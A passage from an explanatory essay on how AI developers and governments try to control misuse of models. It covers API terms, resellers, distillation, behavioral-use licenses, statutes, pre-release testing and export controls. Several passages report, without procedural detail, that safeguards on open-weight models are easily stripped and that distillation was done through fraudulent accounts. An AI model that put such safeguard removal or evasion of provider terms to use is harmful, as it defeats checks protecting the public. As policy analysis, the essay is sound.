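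EU law has no general equivalent of US preemption. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU database rules do not stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract, although national law might. A European court could therefore plausibly hold Ben to Ada's license even if nobody owned the weights, but it would still need some reason to hold Dan to it.

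### An app built on a hosted model

Now suppose OpenAI hosts the image generator. Ben pays for API access and builds a portrait app, and Dan uses the app to make the same deepfake. Dan has accepted Ben's terms but may never have accepted OpenAI's.

OpenAI's 2025 services agreement deals with this by making Ben responsible for everything that people, including Dan, do through his app. Ben must not permit them to break OpenAI's policies. If the politician sues OpenAI over the deepfake, Ben must cover OpenAI's costs, and the agreement's usual cap on liability does not apply. OpenAI would have to bring any claim against Ben in private arbitration rather than in court.

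OpenAI probably has no contract claim against Dan, but it hardly needs one. It can ask Ben to suspend a user's account, or suspend it directly if Ben is slow. It can also cut off Ben, which stops the app for everyone. Ben therefore has a strong reason to police his users, whereas in the open-weight example he had no continuing relationship with Cleo or Dan.

The agreement mostly leaves Ben to decide how to hold Dan to the rules. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) go further for the Prompt-to-Voice feature and oblige customers to require their end users to comply. This is a flow-down clause like BigScience's, except that OpenAI can cut off access for a customer who ignores it.

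#### Resellers

The chain gets longer if Ben sells access to the model itself. Model routers and AI gateways pass requests from many developers to many models, so the provider may see one large account that serves thousands of people it doesn't know. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required any service that lets third parties directly access its models to get its approval first. Using a model only for an app's own features, as Ben's portrait app does, doesn't by itself require approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) points out that such an app must still follow the rest of the policy.

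Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, lists three duties for approved resellers. They must keep safeguards that match OpenAI's, investigate possible violations, and coordinate enforcement so that a user banned by one reseller can't move to another. This last duty will be hard to reconcile with services such as b.ai, a reseller founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which lets customers log in with a blockchain wallet and pay anonymously. Huxiu expects b.ai either to change substantially or to drop OpenAI's models.

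OpenAI also has commercial reasons for the rule. Some resellers draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price, according to Huxiu. Their customers may not get the model they pay for, so they can't easily know which developer's usage policy applies to them. In an audit that Huxiu cites, 45.83% of fingerprint tests failed to confirm the model's identity.

#### Regional and ownership limits

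Anthropic also restricts who may be a customer, regardless of how they intend to use Claude. It bars use from unsupported regions, including China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned by businesses headquartered in those regions, wherever the companies operate. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would therefore be banned. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), a policy update in force since 12 November clarifies which people and businesses the regional limits cover.

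OpenRAIL-M has no such limits, and they would be hard to apply to a public download. Even Anthropic can apply them only if it knows who its customers are and who owns those customers. Resellers and false account details make both harder to find out.

### Outputs travel without a contract

The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights but sends the outputs to the customer. OpenAI assigns the customer whatever rights it has in those outputs, and the customer can publish them anywhere. People who find them online have made no agreement with OpenAI.

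This matters most for distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers queried one of OpenAI's models and used the answers to fine-tune a Llama model. The result, Alpaca, was a much smaller model with output similar to ChatGPT's. Anyone who queries a hosted model like this has accepted the provider's terms. But if a student posts a dataset of a million ChatGPT answers and a start-up trains a rival chatbot on it, the start-up has no contract with OpenAI. On Henderson and Lemley's analysis, OpenAI has no copyright in the answers either.

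In 2025, Henderson and Lemley thought that even the student might not be in breach, because AI companies generally didn't restrict the sharing of outputs. OpenAI has since restricted it in part. Its current policy forbids customers to supply outputs for training models meant to replace OpenAI's own, even if someone else does the training and even if the outputs came from ordinary use of a product. A student who posted the dataset for that purpose would now be in breach. That may not help OpenAI much, since a student can't pay for the loss and the start-up keeps its model.

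Anti-hacking law is unlikely to help. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access to a computer doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A decision from August 2026 makes it even harder to use the law against a company that works through other people's accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the case. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's site for customers, and the court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. By the same logic, OpenAI would have trouble accusing a rival of hacking if users ran the rival's tool to save their own ChatGPT conversations.

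People who allege distillation often ignore these distinctions. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it was accused of "IP theft" because of similarities to the outputs of OpenAI's o1. If nobody owns the outputs, "theft" is the wrong word. To win on breach of contract, OpenAI would have to show that DeepSeek, or someone acting for it, had accepted OpenAI's terms.

Anthropic would have a better claim against Moonshot AI, if the facts are as Anthropic described them in 2026. Moonshot allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send its own customers' questions to Claude. Whoever opened those accounts accepted Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic has someone to sue for breach. Moonshot could reply that copyright law preempts a ban on training competing models. Anthropic could answer that the fake accounts show Moonshot did more than copy, and cite the ruling it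 lost to Reddit.

Moonshot's customers, by contrast, had agreed only to Moonshot's terms. If one of them published Claude's answers and another company trained a model on those answers, Anthropic would have no contract with that company and probably no copyright to enforce against it.

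## Is a license the only lever left once weights are public?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a license is almost the only tool it has left against misuse, and it works mainly on people who were already inclined to behave well. But legislatures, prosecutors and export officials have their own tools, and the developer has several before release.

The case for relying on a license is that a developer can't monitor or withdraw weights once they are public, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said in a July 2026 statement. Safeguards trained into a model are also fragile. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing only 3% of a model's weights disabled its safeguards.

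Other laws give the developer little help. Suppose a developer releases an image generator with a filter that blocks sexual images, and a user removes the filter. Henderson and Lemley don't think this counts as hacking, because the developer had already handed over the whole model. The US Copyright Office has also said that bypassing a model's guardrails doesn't violate the ban on circumventing copyright locks. That leaves the developer with the terms the user accepted. In 2024, when a US agency asked how open models might affect areas such as healthcare and housing, Meta cited the high-risk uses that Llama 2's policy prohibits.

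### Reasons to expect a license to work

Henderson and Lemley partly agree with RAIL's creators that legal review makes companies obey a license even if nobody sues. A company may follow terms it could beat in court because a long case would be expensive. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law wouldn't enforce it.

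Contractor and colleagues also hoped that licenses would establish norms in a field that had few. Such licenses have had some uptake. McDuff and colleagues report that a French government center that advises on digital regulation says it prefers open models whose licenses rule out unethical uses. They also see developers converging on common sets of clauses, based partly on 308 licenses that people made with their online generator. Those licenses are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem, because the generator requires some clauses in every license, and no optional clause appears in more than a quarter of them.

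A license also gives developers a middle option between withholding a model and releasing it without conditions. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It then offered GPT-3 only through an API. A university lab that can't afford to run an API could attach a license instead.

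A license can do harm if it persuades a developer to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. Honest users would benefit, but malicious users would also get the model and could ignore the terms. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell suspects that some developers mostly want relief from the thought that their work helps abusers. A license can give them that relief as soon as they release the model, even if people later misuse it.

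### What happened when people broke the terms

Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sued to enforce its terms, even though good test cases already existed. Stable Diffusion's license, for example, forbids using the model to harass people, and people have used it to make sexual images of others without their consent.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorized and broke its policy, which banned military uses, but it had no practical way to stop the researchers. Within days, Meta announced that it was waiving the ban for US national security agencies and their contractors.

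Public authorities have had more legal options. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make non-consensual sexual images, seeking an injunction and civil penalties under California's unfair competition law. Such a case doesn't depend on whether the defendants accepted a license or whether anyone owns a copyright in the weights. The city did need defendants it could find, and a business with a public website is much easier to find than a person running a model at home.

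#### Who is deterred

The license probably matters most to organizations that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and that might use a model in a forbidden way through carelessness or temptation. For example, if an insurer wants to automate claims decisions, its lawyers may read the license and insist on human review, or tell the staff to pick another model.

The insurer can easily find another model. McDuff and colleagues name several well-known model families without use restrictions, including Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models and IBM's Granite. If one of them is good enough, the license only changes which model the insurer uses. Legal review therefore protects the public best when the restricted model is clearly better than the unrestricted ones.

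Licenses deter some people the developer should want to help. Llama 3.2's policy forbids users to remove safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms discourage researchers from testing a model's safety, while someone planning a crime has no reason to care. Amodei made a similar point about proposals to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models: "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." Licenses also work mainly on legitimate businesses.

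### Objections to RAIL licenses

Leigh Dodds (2022) called licenses "at best, a sticking plaster" in *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI*, a blog post responding to Contractor and colleagues. Dodds's main complaint is that most of the harm may have happened by the time a licensor discovers a breach, and withdrawing permission to use the model does nothing for the victims. Vague clauses also leave users and courts to decide what counts as, say, "untrustworthy information". Dodds would rather have governments regulate powerful AI as they regulate medicines and pesticides, and have developers test it with a limited group of users before wider release.

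Contractor and colleagues presented licenses as a complement to regulation, partly because regulation is slow. They noted that US regulators sued Facebook in December 2020 over acquisitions from 2012 and 2014. Some of Dodds's objections also apply to statutes, since criminals ignore those too and judges have to interpret them. But a prosecutor has powers to investigate and punish that a volunteer licensor lacks. The timing objection is a strong argument for acting before release, which a license can't do.

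Mitchell's objections are about drafting. OpenRAIL-M requires anyone who passes the model on to include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision", but it doesn't say who may enforce them. If someone uses a modified model to harass a stranger online, it is unclear whether the stranger can sue, whether the original developer can, or whether the company that modified the model has to act. Mitchell thinks a stronger license could:

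- require downstream developers to enforce the restrictions
- require them to report suspected violations to the original developer
- let the people harmed by a misuse sue over it

Letting victims sue seems the most valuable of these changes, because victims sometimes notice misuse that the licensor never hears about. It would not resolve the doubts about copyright and contract. Mitchell also observes that a lawsuit can recover only what the violator has, which may be little more than a promise to stop.

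Other critics object to calling these licenses open. Henderson and Lemley cite the lawyer Kate Downing, who makes this objection in her 2023 article *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. In the Open Source Initiative's webinar *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, which included several of the RAIL authors, some participants argued for a separate name such as "responsible source". A new name would settle the argument about labels, but it wouldn't solve the problem of combining material under different licenses. Version 3 of the GPL, a common open source license, doesn't let people add restrictions, so developers can't put RAIL terms on code they received under it.

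### The move to permissive licenses

Several large developers have dropped use restrictions from their newer models. DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models had them, but in January 2025 the company released R1 under the MIT license and expressly allowed people to distill it. Meta likewise released Muse Glimmer under an Apache license.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects, developed OpenMDW, a permissive license specifically for AI models, with companies including Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. Its *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) criticizes earlier model licenses for excluding groups of users or kinds of use. The foundation released version 1.1 on 28 May 2026 and announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA would use it for future models in four families, including Nemotron (Linux Foundation, 2026). When the foundation submitted the license to the Open Source Initiative for approval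 in August, Mike Dolan affirmed in *For Approval* that the license doesn't discriminate against any field of endeavor, which means it contains no list of forbidden uses.

OpenMDW still has a termination clause, but it mainly protects developers. A user who sues the licensor, claiming that the model infringes the user's copyright, loses the right to use the model. One participant in the review objected that people can't check the weights for their own work before they accept the license. Stefano Maffulli (2026) replied in the *For Approval* thread that he saw no injustice in losing a model that you claim was built on your stolen work. Reviewers were still debating the clause on 31 August.

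Competition probably explains much of the shift. Contractor and colleagues had acknowledged research on open source software showing that permissive licenses attract more contributors, and that people may abandon projects with stricter terms. A company lawyer can more easily approve a model with no use restrictions than one with thirteen. Behavioral-use licenses get their force from this legal review, which also gives companies a reason to avoid models that carry them.

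Licenses still restrict the use of some models with public weights. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the analyst Stephen O'Grady surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found 40 that weren't closed, half of them labeled "open weights" and half "weights available". The second label presumably means that the license limits what users may do, though some of those limits are probably commercial.

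#### The EU's open source exemption

EU law gives developers a modest reason to limit their restrictions. The AI Act exempts developers of open source models from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. To qualify, developers must use a license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licenses that ban commercial use or limit user numbers, as Llama's does. They leave room for narrow restrictions that protect safety or fundamental rights, which should include a ban on building weapons. OpenRAIL-M's outright ban on medical advice is harder to defend as narrow. A developer who wants certainty can choose the Apache license.

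### Statutes

Henderson and Lemley think legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A company enforces its terms only when it has a reason to, and they expect developers to sue competitors long before they sue people who misuse a model. Some private rules may also be harmful. If many developers banned all medical diagnosis, for example, the bans could keep a useful tool from patients.

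A contract can prohibit more than a statute can. The First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents US lawmakers from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a private developer can forbid both in its terms. This is a good reason to keep licenses alongside statutes, provided that courts will enforce the licenses. The broader reach of contracts doesn't help much with the worst misuses, such as sexual images of children, because the First Amendment probably doesn't protect those anyway.

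California's AI Transparency Act uses licenses to help enforce a legal requirement. Large providers of generative AI must put a hidden marker in their systems' output, identifying it as AI-made. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system capable of adding the marker. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that capability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Lawmakers passed the act in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026.

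The act fixes one weakness of licenses, because the duty to stop comes from the statute as well as the contract. A court could reject the provider's copyright claim and still order the licensee to stop. But the 96 hours begin only when the provider finds out, and the provider of an open-weight model may never find out. Even if it does, it may have nobody to notify, and the modified file will keep working. The duty also fits badly with permissive licenses such as Apache, whose copyright grant is irrevocable.

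### Safeguards before release

Before publishing the weights, a developer can change the model or decide not to release it. Stability AI told the same US agency in 2024 that it filters unsafe content out of its training data and then tunes its models to behave more safely. It mentioned its license last. Filtering has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user can't unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. The user can still add that knowledge with further training, but needs suitable data and some skill.

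Researchers are also trying to make harmful modification harder. In 2023, Henderson and others proposed "self-destructing" models, which developers train so that adapting them to a harmful task takes much more work. An attacker with unlimited resources can still succeed. For now, users can often easily remove the safeguards on open-weight models, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

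Testing before release could identify models that are too dangerous to publish. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Testing can prevent harm that a license could only respond to, but only if someone has the power to block the release of a model that fails. In the US, that power may conflict with the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any government permit system regardless.

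Supporters of open models also want a higher standard of evidence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that any rule restricting open development should rest on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. It cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found it unclear whether AI would help cyberattackers more than defenders. This is fair, but waiting for evidence is risky when nobody can undo a release. Open models are also improving quickly. Hedlin reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

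### Export controls

Export controls work much better on hosted models than on published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the June 2026 restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The US Commerce Department required a government license before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all customers worldwide.

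Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because training a powerful model takes huge numbers of them. Amodei wants the US to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Chip controls can also limit who runs the largest open-weight models, which need specialized hardware, but these controls do little about models small enough to run on a personal device.

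China's government can also influence what gets released, because most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech, and thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. If it told Chinese companies to stop publishing weights, that would affect the supply of new models far more than any American developer's license would.

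### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Amodei made his statement during a public argument in July 2026. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed an open letter defending open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

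Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. The letter's safety argument was that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while defenders would need years to protect people against it. Amodei wanted testing to settle such questions, and also proposed chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. None of these measures relies on use restrictions in licenses.

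Both sides have money at stake. Webster points out that Anthropic and OpenAI face cheaper competition from Chinese models that customers can run and modify themselves. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow those competitors, though a ban on using their models would protect Anthropic more directly. Companies that build products on free weights, or sell the hardware to run them, benefit when the weights stay free. These interests don't make the letter's safety claims or Amodei's fears about biology wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer test results to either side's assurances.
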